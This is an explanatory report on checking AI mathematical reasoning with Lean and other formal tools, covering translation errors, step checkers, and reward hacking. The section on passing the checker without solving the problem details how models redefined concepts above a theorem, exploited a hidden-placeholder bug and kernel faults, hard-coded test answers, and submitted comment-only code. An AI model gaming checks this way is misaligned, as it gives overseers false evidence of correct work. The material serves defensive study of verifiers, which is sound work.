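Except for GPT-4o, released in 2024, every model these researchers tested both with and without Python has at most 32 billion parameters. The results therefore don't show whether the gap persists in the strongest models of late 2026. Those models probably need Python less for arithmetic, and they may solve so many competition problems in text alone that Python can add little. It should still help with long searches. To measure the benefit, an evaluator would have to run the same model with and without Python, on problems hard enough to leave room for improvement and with a generous token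 limit in both cases.

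## From ordinary language to a statement Lean can check

Lean never sees the user's original wording, so a mistranslated question can compile and have a valid proof while the real question remains open.

### Translations that compile and go wrong

Suppose a market stall pays £3 for its pitch and makes £2 on each item it sells, and someone asks whether it can ever lose money. It can, because after one sale it is down by £1. A model that wrongly thinks otherwise might write this in Lean:

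```lean
theorem no_loss (n : ℕ) : 0 ≤ 2 * n - 3 := by
  exact Nat.zero_le _
```

Natural numbers are a sensible choice for counting items, but subtraction on them stops at zero in Lean, so 2 − 3 is 0 and the theorem holds for every n. The proof uses only the fact that no natural number is below zero. If the model converts n to an integer before subtracting, the claim becomes false, and Lean will accept a disproof with n = 1.

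This kind of subtraction can also make a true claim false, as in the reordered sum of powers of 11 earlier. A prover could then use up its whole budget looking for a proof that doesn't exist.

Contradictory assumptions are harder to spot. A theorem of the form "if A, then B" can fail only when A holds and B does not, so if A can never hold, the theorem is true whatever B is. *Autoformalizer with Tool Feedback* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents an example as one of its model's successes. In the original problem, a ladies' club has 100 members, each of whom has had tea with exactly 56 others. The 50 members of the Board have all had tea with one another. The task is to prove that the club can be split into two groups so that each member has had tea with everyone else in her group.

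The proof in words is a counting argument. Each Board member has had tea with the other 49 and so with 7 ladies outside the Board, which makes 350 pairs. Each of the other 50 ladies has at most 49 partners outside the Board, so she needs at least 7 on it. That accounts for all 350 pairs, so each has exactly 7 partners on the Board, and the ladies outside it must all have had tea with one another.

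The model represents the club as a simple graph, a network in which no point connects to itself, and describes the Board like this:

`∃ S, S.card = 50 ∧ ∀ u ∈ S, ∀ v ∈ S, G.Adj u v`

This requires a set of 50 points in which every u connects to every v. The model left out the condition that u and v must be different, so each point must also connect to itself, which is impossible in a simple graph. No such Board exists, so a prover can finish the theorem in a line or two without any counting. The language models used to check the translation approved it and described it as exact. Guo and colleagues reject another system's version of the same problem partly because its assumptions are contradictory.

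A developer can test for this fault by having a prover try to derive a contradiction from the assumptions alone. If the prover succeeds, the statement is useless. If it fails, the assumptions may still be contradictory.

*LongCat-Flash-Prover* includes a translation of the same problem, written without tools, that does require two different ladies. However, it gives each lady a list of 56 partners and allows one lady to list another who does not list her. The resulting claim is false, because the club may have no suitable split if each lady outside the Board lists all 50 Board members and only 6 others.

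Experts make such mistakes too. For *Discover and Prove*, Liu, Yin and colleagues had Lean specialists recheck two expert-written benchmarks. They found about 15 mismatches among the 244 problems in miniF2F and about 20 among the 149 in FIMO, a set based on problems proposed for the International Mathematical Olympiad. The most common fault, with eight cases in each set, concerned maximum and minimum values. A proof that the largest value of a quantity is 10 must show that the quantity never exceeds 10 and that it reaches 10. A formal statement that leaves out the second part would be just as provable with 11 in place of 10.

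Other statements gave away part of the answer. In one miniF2F problem, the solver has to write a number in the form (a + √b)/c and find a + b + c, but the formal version supplied c = 2 as an assumption.

### Write, compile, judge, revise

Guo and colleagues trained a model, ATF-32B, to translate problems into formal statements (autoformalization) in a loop:

1. The model writes a formal statement and puts `sorry` where the proof would go.
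2. Lean compiles it. Because `sorry` stands in for the proof, any errors come from the statement.
3. If the statement compiles, two other language models compare it with the original problem and explain any differences.
4. If Lean or the judging models find a fault, the model revises the statement and has Lean compile it again. The loop ends when the statement passes both checks.

A transcript in *LongCat-Flash-Prover* shows what each check contributes. The task is to prove that a father can give ten identical balls to his six sons in 126 ways if each son gets at least one. The model's first statement compiles, but it requires a function defined on six sons to take ten different values. The judging model flags this requirement as impossible and also flags the statement for treating the balls as distinguishable.

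The model then correctly describes a distribution as six natural numbers, each at least 1, that add up to 10. Lean rejects the statement because it filters the set of all lists of six natural numbers, which is infinite. In its third attempt, the model restricts each number to the range from 0 to 10. Both checks pass, and this time the statement is faithful.

To train ATF-32B, Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on 24,000 examples of the loop based on trajectories from Claude 4 Sonnet. They then repeatedly had the model translate new problems and retrained it on the attempts that passed both checks. Finally, they used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. They preferred the response that needed fewer revisions.

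### How reliable is the check on meaning?

Lean can check whether a formal statement compiles, but a language model judges whether it matches the original problem. Guo and colleagues measured how often their two judging models erred, using 800 problems, each with one correct formal statement and several versions containing small, deliberate mistakes. On their own, one model approved 8.3% of the faulty statements and the other 9.5%. When both had to approve, they accepted only 5.8% of the faulty statements but rejected 40.3% of the correct ones.

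Revision gives a faulty statement more chances to pass. If a model submitted four faulty statements in a row, and the judges' errors were independent, it would have about a 21% chance of getting at least one approved. Real errors are probably correlated, since a judging model that misses a fault once may well miss it again.

Human audits are therefore important. Three experts examined 100 translations per benchmark and decided each case by majority vote. The table compares their decisions with the judging models' results, for one attempt per problem. CombiBench contains 100 combinatorics problems, and most of FormalMath-Lite is at high-school level. The Goedel formalizer was the strongest earlier system in the comparison.

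| System | Who judged the meaning | FormalMath-Lite | ProverBench | CombiBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATF-32B, no tools | Models | 72.9% | 60.9% | 23.7% |
| ATF-32B, Lean only | Models | 81.1% | 75.7% | 41.7% |
| ATF-32B, both checks | Models | 94.5% | 89.8% | 65.4% |
| ATF-32B, both checks | Experts | 95% | 85% | 49% |
| Goedel formalizer | Models | 85.4% | 79.7% | 36.3% |
| Goedel formalizer | Experts | 92% | 81% | 22% |

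Lean's feedback helps a good deal. The further gain from the check on meaning is harder to interpret, because ATF-32B revises its statements until the judging models approve them, and the same models then score the results. When the experts judge the statements instead, ATF-32B's lead over the Goedel formalizer shrinks from 9 points to 3 on FormalMath-Lite and from 10 to 4 on ProverBench, but only from 29 to 27 on CombiBench.

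The judging models' approval is also least reliable on CombiBench. If the experts' sample was typical, at least a quarter of the translations the models approved there were wrong. The experts could see the models' verdicts and ask Claude for help, so their errors may not be fully independent of the models' errors.

LongCat's scores are higher, but a problem counts as solved if any of eight translations passes. A language model again judges the translations, and LongCat was trained with the same kind of check.

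| Benchmark | LongCat, no tools | LongCat, with tools | Claude Opus 4.5, no tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| CombiBench | 83.0% | 97.0% | 92.0% |
| FormalMath-Lite | 98.6% | 99.8% | 97.9% |
| MathOlympiad-Bench | 93.3% | 99.2% | 94.4% |
| miniF2F | 99.2% | 100% | 98.0% |
| ProofNet | 87.1% | 97.9% | 90.9% |
| ProverBench | 95.2% | 100% | 94.8% |
| PutnamBench | 89.9% | 98.1% | 93.5% |

Without tools, Claude, a general model, did better than LongCat on four of the seven sets. Tools put LongCat ahead on all seven, with the largest gains on CombiBench and ProofNet. However, these scores depend heavily on the evaluation. ATF-32B scores 70.0% on CombiBench in LongCat's comparison and 92.2% in the paper that introduced ATF-32B, even though both figures allow eight attempts. A score of 100% means that the judging model approved at least one translation of every problem, and some approved translations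 may be wrong.

### Translating one step at a time

Checking the steps of an ordinary solution requires many more translations, but each one is smaller. *Safe* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) splits a solution into steps and has GPT-4o write a Lean theorem for each step that needs checking. The known facts become the theorem's assumptions, and the new claim becomes its goal. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 then tries up to 16 times to prove the theorem. Each step gets one of four labels: no check needed, translation failed, proved, or not proved.

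For example, suppose a shirt costs $14.40 after a 60% discount, and a solution concludes that the original price was $36. The Lean theorem assumes that the sale price is 14.40 and equals 0.4 times the original price, and its goal is to prove that the original price is 36. Lean can check this easily, but the factor of 0.4 comes from the translation. If the solution had misread "60% off" as "60% of" and the translator had copied the mistake into the assumptions, Lean would have accepted an original price of $24.

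The researchers applied the method to solutions that Llama 3.1 wrote for 500 competition problems. GPT-4o turned 30,809 of the 43,652 steps, or about 71%, into Lean statements that compiled. The prover proved 25,017 of those, or 57% of all steps. Another language model judged 18.6% of the compiled statements to be poor translations.

The prover's verdicts only weakly indicate whether a solution is right. Of the steps it failed to prove, 40.4% came from solutions with a correct answer, compared with 56.7% of the steps it proved. The 40.4% isn't exactly a false-alarm rate, since a solution can reach the right answer through a wrong step. But a correct step may also go unproved because it was translated badly or its proof was too hard to find.

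Liu, Yuan and colleagues therefore trained a very small neural network to estimate from the sequence of states whether the final answer is right, rather than rejecting a solution because of one unproved step. They then combined its score with that of a process reward model, a language model that scores each step by how likely it is to lead to a correct answer. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500 when a system picks the best of five solutions. As a control, the researchers combined the process reward model with an outcome reward model, which scores the whole solution without formal checks.

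| Model that wrote the solutions | Single solution | Process reward model | With outcome reward model | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 26.1% | 34.7% | 35.6% | 36.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.1% | 58.1% | 59.6% | 60.0% |
| DeepSeek-Math 7B | 40.8% | 49.7% | 50.1% | 52.4% |
| GPT-4o | 76.9% | 79.8% | 79.8% | 80.4% |

Safe comes out ahead every time, but its gain over the control is below one point for three of the four models and 2.3 points for DeepSeek-Math. Much of the apparent benefit of formal checking may therefore come from combining two different scores. Safe also makes roughly four to eight times as many calls to language models as a process reward model does.

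### Finding the missing premises

Most arguments outside mathematics leave some premises unstated. *VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) translates each step into first-order logic, a formal language for statements about all or some objects, and checks it with an automated solver called Z3 instead of Lean. If the earlier statements imply the step, it passes. If they contradict it, the system reports a contradiction. Otherwise, a language model looks for a supporting premise in the question, a source document or common sense, and Z3 checks whether the step now follows. If it still doesn't, the system marks it as ungrounded. Steps that the model could not translate get a separate label.

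In one example, Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with a parent, and under the rules in a document, children under 21 who live with a parent receive benefits. One step in the chain of thought is that Charlie is at most 18 in 2023. Nothing so far connects birth years to ages, so the language model makes this step follow by adding the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth.

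Feng, Weir and colleagues say that the premise "Charlie is at most 15" would have produced a contradiction. By their own definitions, the step would be ungrounded, because the premise sets only an upper limit, which a 15-year-old would satisfy. The difference matters because the system responds to an ungrounded step by looking for another premise, and a language model might invent one that fits.

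A chain of thought passes only if every step passes. The experiments all used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and covered three kinds of questions: logic puzzles from ProofWriter, biomedical questions from BioASQ, and tax-law questions from SARA.

| Questions | Answers correct | Reasoning passed | Correct among those that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | 75.8% | 45.2% | 94.1% |
| Biomedicine | 81.4% | 25.3% | 84.3% |
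| Tax law | 80.0% | 15.2% | 87.0% |

A pass is useful evidence that an answer is correct in logic puzzles, and weaker evidence in tax law. In biomedicine, answers that passed were only 2.9 percentage points more accurate than answers overall. Outside logic puzzles, a failure is little evidence that an answer is wrong, because the system rejected the reasoning behind about three quarters of the correct biomedical answers and five in six of the correct tax-law answers. Some of that reasoning may have been faulty even though the answers were correct. The most common problem was ungrounded steps.

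When the researchers gave Claude the error reports and asked it to revise, the pass rate rose from 15.2% to 25.2% in tax law, from 25.3% to 33.4% in biomedicine, and from 45.2% to 60.1% on logic puzzles. Accuracy rose by only 1.4 points in tax law and 0.6 in biomedicine, and fell by 1.7 on the puzzles, so Claude mostly learned from the reports how to present an argument that passes.

The verdicts were also useful for choosing training examples. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 51.1% on the logic puzzles after training on chains of thought that had passed, compared with 47.3% after training on randomly chosen ones. On biomedical questions the difference was 1.2 points.

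### Formal verdicts as rewards and labels

Safe and VeriCoT translate reasoning after a model has written it. *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediates* (Chen, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) introduces a method called PRoSFI, which trains the model to write the formal version itself. Beside each step in words, the model lists the earlier facts it used, the rule it applied and the conclusion in formal notation. A prover then checks whether the facts imply the conclusion, so the model doesn't need to write proofs.

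The reward is 1 if the answer is correct and every step passes, 0.3 if the answer is correct but a step fails, 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format, and 0 otherwise. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 769 logic problems and compared this reward with an outcome reward and with a version in which the model wrote full Lean proofs. Another language model judged whether the reasoning was sound.

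| Training | Correct answers, hard set | Sound and correct, hard set | Sound and correct, harder new set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward | 91.3% | 22.0% | 11.9% |
| Full Lean proofs | 92.3% | 33.1% | 10.5% |
| PRoSFI | 93.0% | 76.1% | 56.1% |

Soundness improved greatly without a loss of accuracy. With full Lean proofs, only 13.8% of attempts on the hard set earned the top reward, so the model had few good examples to learn from. However, the problems already came with their premises in formal notation, which removes most of the translation difficulty. The formal steps may also omit part of the written reasoning, so even the top reward does not guarantee that the whole explanation is sound.

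*Conflict-Aware Fusion* (2025) describes a similar plan that uses Lean's verdicts as rewards for individual steps. In a test, a rule-based program translated 187 logic questions into Lean. Lean's verdicts matched the benchmark's labels on 99.0% of the cases labelled true. They matched less often on cases labelled false, because the benchmark counts a claim as false when it doesn't follow from the given facts, whereas Lean needs a proof that the claim is false. The paper proposes either adding an axiom that closes this gap or using Lean only for true claims.

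Developers could also use formal verdicts as labels to train a process reward model, which could then score new steps without calling a prover. These labels would be much cheaper than human ones, such as the about 800,000 step labels in PRM800K.

The model could learn the prover's weaknesses along with its correct judgments. A "proved" label is fairly trustworthy if the translation is faithful, but "not proved" also covers valid steps that the tools could not handle. In Safe's data, the prover succeeded on 82.1% of statements in number theory and 72.3% in geometry, so a model trained directly on those labels might give geometry steps lower scores. Liu, Yuan and colleagues avoided this by training their small network to predict whether the final answer was right, using the formal verdicts only as inputs.

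### Proving things about software

Outside pure mathematics, formal methods suit programs best, because both the code and the conditions it must meet can be exact. A proof can cover all inputs, not just the ones tested. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) cites Amazon's authorization language Cedar, which has a specification in Lean. Amazon tests the production code against this specification, so part of the assurance still comes from testing.

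Whoever writes a specification can easily leave something out. If a specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input.

Tan found that such gaps matter in training. The reward of a model learning to write verified programs in the language Dafny rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but partly because the model exploited weak specifications. Tan then removed the weak tasks and trained a model to use the verifier's feedback over several turns, and the share of programs that passed rose from 9.7% to 31.1%.

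Even experts can take a long time to write a good formal statement. Tan notes that in the Liquid Tensor Experiment, a project to check a modern theorem in Lean, a team of mathematicians needed a month just to translate the statement of the key intermediate result. Software specifications are usually less abstract, but the people who know what a program should do may not know a formal language.

### Law, medicine and ethics

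The best argument for formal checks in law is that some legal reasoning follows fixed rules. For example, a claim for benefits can depend on whether Charlie is under 21 and lives with a parent, and a solver can detect when a model applies that rule incorrectly. VeriCoT also lists the premises behind each conclusion, so a lawyer or doctor who doesn't trust the final verdict can still look for doubtful premises without reconstructing the whole argument.

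However, the solver cannot check whether a premise is true. Feng, Weir and colleagues add a language model to judge this, and it rated 83.9% of the common-sense premises in tax law acceptable, but its judgments can be wrong.

Vague terms and claims with exceptions are also hard to translate. A translator can turn "the driver took reasonable care" into `ReasonableCare(driver)`, but the solver treats that as a label without meaning. It can check what follows if the driver took reasonable care, but not whether the driver did, which may be what the court has to decide. In medicine, many important claims are true of most patients but not all. "This drug lowers blood pressure" becomes false if the translator applies it to every patient, and plain first-order logic has no direct way to express "usually".

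Disputed premises are the main obstacle in ethics. Suppose a model argues that breaking a promise is always wrong, that a certain act would break a promise, and that the act is therefore wrong. A solver will confirm that the argument is valid, but someone who thinks it is right to break a promise to save a life will reject the first premise, and the proof gives them no reason to accept it.

If a translator includes both principles, they can contradict each other in a particular case, and then any statement can be proved, as in the theorem about the ladies' club. VeriCoT prevents this by discarding any new premise that conflicts with what it has already accepted. But in a real dispute, this means it keeps whichever principle it happens to accept first and discards the other.

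## How models pass the checker without solving the problem

The reward can be unsound even when the formal statement is faithful. In reinforcement learning, the model earns its reward when the training software reports success, and Lean's kernel is only one part of that software. Other parts determine which file Lean compiles, which commands the file may contain and which theorem counts as the answer. A gap in any of these parts lets a model earn the reward without a proof, which researchers call reward hacking.

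*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes the kernel as checking only one step between the original problem and the reported score. People have to check the remaining steps in other ways. The paper reports automatic checks on about 10,000 problems in 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks, which found 398 faults that a machine could confirm, including false theorems and theorems with contradictory assumptions. A model trained on a theorem with contradictory assumptions can earn the full reward by finding the contradiction.

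### The surge at step 80

The best-documented case comes from the training of Meituan's prover, described in *LongCat-Flash-Prover*. The share of training attempts that passed rose sharply around step 80 of reinforcement learning, and the LongCat team found that the model was cheating.

At that time, the training software checked that the file compiled and still contained the target theorem as given. The model could edit everything else in the file, which is useful because long proofs need helper lemmas. But in Lean, the meaning of a theorem depends on the lines above it. Suppose a theorem states that 7 divides a certain number. If an earlier line changes the meaning of "divides" so that every number divides every other, the theorem reads as before but is trivial to prove. The kernel correctly accepts the proof, and comparing the theorem's text with the original shows no change.

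The team wrote a program that converts each Lean file into a syntax tree, a structured record of its parts, and rejects files with parts that could be used to cheat. They added this check to the reward and resumed training from step 80. They then gave 1,024 training problems to two models, one trained with the flawed reward and one with the repaired reward.

| | Flawed reward, step 100 | Repaired reward, step 96 |
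|---|---|---|
| Proofs that compiled | 1,003 | 715 |
| Also matched the target theorem | 999 | 702 |
| Also passed the check of the file's structure | 286 | 499 |
| Share of compiled proofs that were invalid | 71.5% | 30.2% |

Comparing the target theorem caught only 4 of the 717 invalid proofs from the first model. That model's compilation rate was 28 percentage points higher than the second's, but it produced 213 fewer valid proofs.

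The second model still had a high share of invalid proofs. Its training resumed at about the time of the surge, so the model may have kept some of the tricks. The structural check may also reject valid proofs, since a file can define its own notation for convenience. But the check could miss a trick the team had not thought of, so both percentages are estimates.

*Kevin* (2025) describes a model trained by reinforcement learning to write fast code for graphics processors, and offers an explanation for how quickly such tricks can spread. Reward hacking typically appears when the tasks are too hard for the model, because the attempts that cheat may then be the only ones that earn a reward. GRPO makes this worse because it gives a rare success in a group a much larger advantage than a common one.

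### Kinds of invalid proof

The LongCat team found nine patterns of cheating. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) lists six kinds of attack that the benchmark's checks have to stop. The benchmark consists of 68 open problems from a website that collects Paul Erdős's questions, so there are no known solutions to compare with. The table combines the two lists.

| Kind of failure | What happens | Main defence |
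|---|---|---|
| Altered statement | The file proves an easier theorem under the same name, or stops Lean before it reaches the real one | Compare the theorem with a trusted copy |
| Added assumption | The file declares a new axiom, or adds an assumption that the problem does not contain | List the axioms and compare the compiled statement |
| Changed meaning | The file redefines a concept or symbol that the theorem uses | Compare every definition the statement depends on |
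| Unproved placeholder | The proof relies on `sorry`, sometimes without the usual warning | List the axioms |
| Skipped check | Commands in the file add a theorem without sending it to the kernel | Restrict commands and recheck everything with a fresh kernel |
| Tampering | Code that runs during compilation interferes with the checker | Compile in a sandbox and decide the verdict outside it |
| Faulty kernel | The kernel itself accepts an invalid proof | Recheck with an independent kernel |

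Proofs written in good faith can also fail these checks. Lean's native evaluation runs a calculation as compiled code and accepts the result without having the kernel repeat it. *The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23* (2026) reports that this was 100 to 1,000 times faster than evaluation by the kernel. But the proof then depends on Lean's compiler and on the compiled code matching the definitions in the file. In a small test, Lean accepted a proof of a false statement when the researchers used code compiled from an out-of-date definition. They therefore also produced a proof in which the kernel evaluates every step.

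Strict checkers reject proofs that use native evaluation because it adds an axiom to those the proof depends on. One of LongCat's published sketches uses native evaluation only to calculate that the least common multiple of 8 and 3 is 24. A strict checker would reject any proof built on that sketch, although the calculation is correct and the kernel could easily do it.

### A placeholder without a warning

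DeepSeek-Prover-V2 benefited from a bug in Lean. In versions before 4.20.0, one of Lean's search tactics could report success while leaving a gap in the proof, without the usual warning about `sorry`. Ammanamanchi and colleagues trace at least three of the model's claimed solutions to this bug, one on miniF2F and two on PutnamBench.

Kudryashov and Rute (2025) discussed the fault on Zulip, the Lean community's chat forum. Rute pointed out that the faulty proof passed the editor, an ordinary build and lean4checker, which rechecks a file's compiled contents with the kernel. Lean had never added the theorem to those contents, so lean4checker found nothing wrong. A checker therefore has to confirm that the compiled contents include the required theorem, as well as that they are valid.

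In *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, Bodla and Yang (2026) measured how much this kind of fault can affect a benchmark. Using Lean 4.15.0, they listed the axioms used in every compiled proof from three provers on four benchmarks. The table gives the results for the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek prover on 659 PutnamBench problems. Tree search, their own method, uses the results of Lean's checks to choose which proof plans to explore.

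| Method and number of attempts | Solved before the audit | Solved after the audit | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent proofs, 32 | 13 | 9 | 31% |
| Independent proofs, 128 | 18 | 10 | 44% |
| Tree search, 32 | 27 | 16 | 41% |
| Tree search, 128 | 44 | 25 | 43% |

Before the audit, going from 32 to 128 independent proofs seemed to solve five more problems, but only one of the five had actually been solved. Tree search still did better after the audit, though its lead at 32 attempts shrank from 14 problems to 7.

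The audit found no hidden placeholders in successful proofs from the Goedel and Kimina provers, or from DeepSeek's prover on the other three benchmarks. The high rates therefore apply only to DeepSeek's prover on one benchmark. A search guided by compilation could in principle favour attempts that exploit the fault, but Bodla and Yang do not attribute their counts to the search. With 128 attempts, the two methods lost almost the same share.

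### Tools for checking untrusted proofs

Comparator, the strictest check that Lean's developers recommend, starts from a trusted file with the theorem and a second file with the submitted proof. Reservoir's *Comparator*, a page in Lean's package directory, gives the steps:

1. Comparator builds each file in a sandbox and exports the result as data.
2. It checks that the theorem, and every definition the theorem depends on, is the same in both files.
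3. It checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms.
4. It sends the submission through Lean's kernel again. The user can also have it run nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust.

The second step catches the trick with "divides", which a comparison of the theorem's text would miss.

Adamczewski and Bloom use Comparator and keep the model's workspace separate from the checker. The model can run any command in its own container, but only its Lean source text leaves the container, so changing its local copy of Mathlib doesn't affect the check. They still have to trust the kernel, Comparator and the sandbox. Strict checking matters a great deal here because the best of the five AI systems they tested, GPT-6 Astra, solved only 3% of the problems, so a single false pass would have changed that result substantially.

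SafeVerify is an older, independent tool with the same purpose, and it also compares the submission with a target, limits the axioms and rechecks the proof with the kernel. *OEIS Open* (2026) used it to check proofs of conjectures from an encyclopedia of number sequences, then rechecked the results with Comparator. The paper reports that Comparator confirmed every accepted solution except those to five conjectures whose formal statements had an unusual defect. Comparator also verified two proofs that SafeVerify had rejected only because it ran out of resources.

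SafeVerify has gaps. In a Zulip discussion (Böving, Rute and Wieser, 2025), Rute explained that it trusts any file the submission imports and warned that such tools can reject proofs over very small differences in wording. In training, each of those rejections would penalize a correct proof.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend the strictest possible checking in reinforcement learning. Xin and colleagues report that their lighter check is substantially faster than tools such as Comparator, so the strictest checking would slow training. A developer could compromise by running a light check on every attempt and Comparator on a sample of those that passed. If the two checks began to disagree more often, the model might be learning to exploit the light one.

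### Faults in the kernel and around it

These tools all rely on a kernel, and researchers found several faults in Lean's kernel during 2026. In an early example, discussed on Zulip in January, Hanson had written a file that SafeVerify accepted as a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem (Hanson and GasStationManager, 2026). The trick involved the kernel's built-in handling of natural numbers. When asked whether the proof was valid, Hanson compared it to MissingNo, a Pokémon character that appears in the games only because of a glitch.

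In July, Patrick Hulin found another fault with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026), the fault could make the kernel accept a proof of any statement, but only if hostile code ran in the same process as the kernel. The fault did not affect Comparator.

A more serious fault emerged within days. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which is that repeatedly halving even numbers, and tripling odd numbers and adding one, always leads to 1. The disproof contained no `sorry` but exploited a missing check in the kernel. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a false statement and reported the fault. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026) confirms that this fault could get past Comparator.

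*Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, by skybrian, quotes at length from Leonardo de Moura's account of the episode. Lean's developers pushed a fix one hour after the report. Kumar's file had also passed a week-old version of nanoda, because it also exploited an unrelated fault in nanoda. Kumar believed the timing was a coincidence, but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's fault.

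De Moura concludes that independent kernels still help, since the file needed two separate faults to pass both. But users have to keep both kernels up to date, and the second kernel has to be truly independent. Another checker, lean4lean, had the same fault as the official kernel because its developers had ported that part of the official kernel's code.

The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* (2026) lists fixes for five definite soundness faults, including the two from July. Two of the five faults affected users of Comparator. In September, the security company Trail of Bits described a fault outside the kernel in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026). It let a nonsensical proof get the blue check marks that Lean's editor gives to proved theorems. The company found the fault while using GPT-5.6 to review code.

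None of these 2026 reports describes a model that exploited a kernel fault to earn a reward during training. The Collatz file also depended on metaprogramming, in which a Lean file runs code that builds other Lean code. It sent a declaration directly to the kernel, bypassing Lean's normal processing, which would have caught the error. Developers can prevent this exploit by banning such commands in submitted proofs, and a competition problem should rarely need them.

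### What people still have to read

In some problems, the model must supply part of the statement. For example, the trusted file might leave a gap for whether the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, is true or false. A submission could fill the gap with the hypothesis itself, then prove that the hypothesis is true exactly when it is true. Comparator would accept this, so its documentation says that a person or another tool must always check such answers. The harder version of PutnamBench has the same problem, because the model must supply the answer as well as the proof.

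People also have to read the definitions that a theorem's statement depends on, but not every definition in its proof. For example, *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (2026) examines a complaint about the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis from Levent Alpöge's archive, which is that the archive contains a condition that always holds. The final theorem could be weaker than it appears if its statement uses that condition, but not if the condition occurs only inside the proof, because the kernel still checks that the theorem follows.

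The Mathlib Initiative and the organization that develops Lean reported that two tools, including Comparator, had compared the theorem with a separate statement that uses only Mathlib's definitions. A reader therefore has to understand that statement and the definitions behind it, but not the proof, which is far too large to read. Separately, nanoda checked 1,484,729 declarations and found no errors.

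### Python programs that pass without solving the problem

Programs can pass a set of tests without solving the problem behind them. Suppose a model has to write a function that counts the regions inside a circle when straight lines join every pair of n points on its edge and no three lines cross at the same place. For one to five points, the answers are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. The model might write a program that returns 2ⁿ⁻¹, or one that looks up the five answers in a table. Both programs pass tests on those five cases. With six points, however, there are 31 regions, and the first program returns 32 while the second has no answer.

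The first program is a guess based on the tests, and the second is hard-coded. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) defines hard-coding as writing code whose answers come from the test cases instead of a computation. Both programs fail hidden tests that include a large enough case.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) describes a coding agent that must make its function pass a file of tests. Some files contain tests that expect two different outputs for the same input. An honest program can't pass them all, so a pass is evidence of cheating. Some cheating programs checked for particular test inputs and returned stored answers. Others kept track of earlier calls so they could return a different answer the second time. To find where the cheating code entered, the researchers had a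 language model examine 166 edits from 42 attempts that involved cheating.

Hard-coding is less useful when the reward depends on the final answer to a mathematics problem, because the model has to know the answer before writing it into the code. But a model might still work out an answer in words and then run a program that only prints it. That program would count as a successful tool call, and its output would contain the final answer, so neither measure shows that the code computed anything.

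Rewarding tool calls directly can encourage models to pass the checker without solving the problem. When Song and colleagues rewarded every successful call, their model sometimes submitted code that consisted only of comments, which earned the reward because it ran without an error.

In early experiments for *Kevin*, a 7-billion-parameter model often copied or called the slow reference program it was supposed to replace. The researchers switched to a more capable 32-billion-parameter model, which needed such shortcuts less. It still took a subtler one, rewriting the simple operations and leaving the computationally intensive ones, such as convolutions, to the existing PyTorch library. The researchers then gave no reward to any response that used PyTorch's ready-made operations.

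## Whether the reasoning stays sound and readable

A model can reach the right answer without cheating and still fail to justify it, and access to Python may make this more common. Such failures matter to anyone who has to rely on the argument or find a mistake in it, though perhaps not to someone who only wants a number.

### Right answers with weaker arguments

Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025), in *From Proof to Program*, call this failure tool-induced myopia. A model with an interpreter narrows its reasoning to what the tool can compute. The code runs correctly, but the reasoning is incomplete. A model that uses Python for a calculation within a full derivation does not have this fault.

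One of the problems is to find every set of six consecutive positive integers, n to n + 5, that can be split into three pairs so that the products of two pairs add up to the product of the third. Gemini 2.5 Flash works through three cases by algebra, one of which gives n² − 3n − 18 = 0, so n = 6. It then writes a Python script that tests all the pairings for each n up to some limit. The script finds n = 1, 2 and 6, and the model writes that this "strongly suggests these are the only solutions".

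They are, but a search up to a limit cannot exclude larger ones. The missing argument is short. The two products that are added come to at least n(n + 3) + (n + 1)(n + 2), and the remaining product is at most (n + 4)(n + 5). Any solution therefore satisfies

2n² + 6n + 2 ≤ n² + 9n + 20, or (n − 6)(n + 3) ≤ 0

so n is at most 6, and checking six values completes the proof. The model had already written down this quadratic, but used it only to find one solution.

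To measure how common this is, the researchers collected 1,679 competition problems for which GPT-5 judged Python helpful but not sufficient. They tested seven models on 1,000 of these problems, with and without an interpreter, using four measures:

- Accuracy is the share of correct final answers.
- The miss rate is the share of steps in a reference solution that GPT-5 cannot find in the model's solution.
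- The step score is a process reward model's rating of the individual steps.
- The win rate is how often GPT-5 prefers the solution written with Python to the same model's text-only solution.

The last three measures cover only solutions with correct answers. In the table, the text-only figure comes first.

| Model | Accuracy | Miss rate | Step score | Win rate with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
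| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.0% → 28.7% | 45.7% → 49.9% | 93.0% → 88.9% | 41.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.6% → 27.0% | 48.1% → 49.9% | 88.6% → 85.9% | 45.6% |
| o4-mini | 45.1% → 64.4% | 45.5% → 47.6% | 73.6% → 67.9% | 50.9% |
| GPT-5 | 67.5% → 71.9% | 38.8% → 43.8% | 57.5% → 50.2% | 44.0% |
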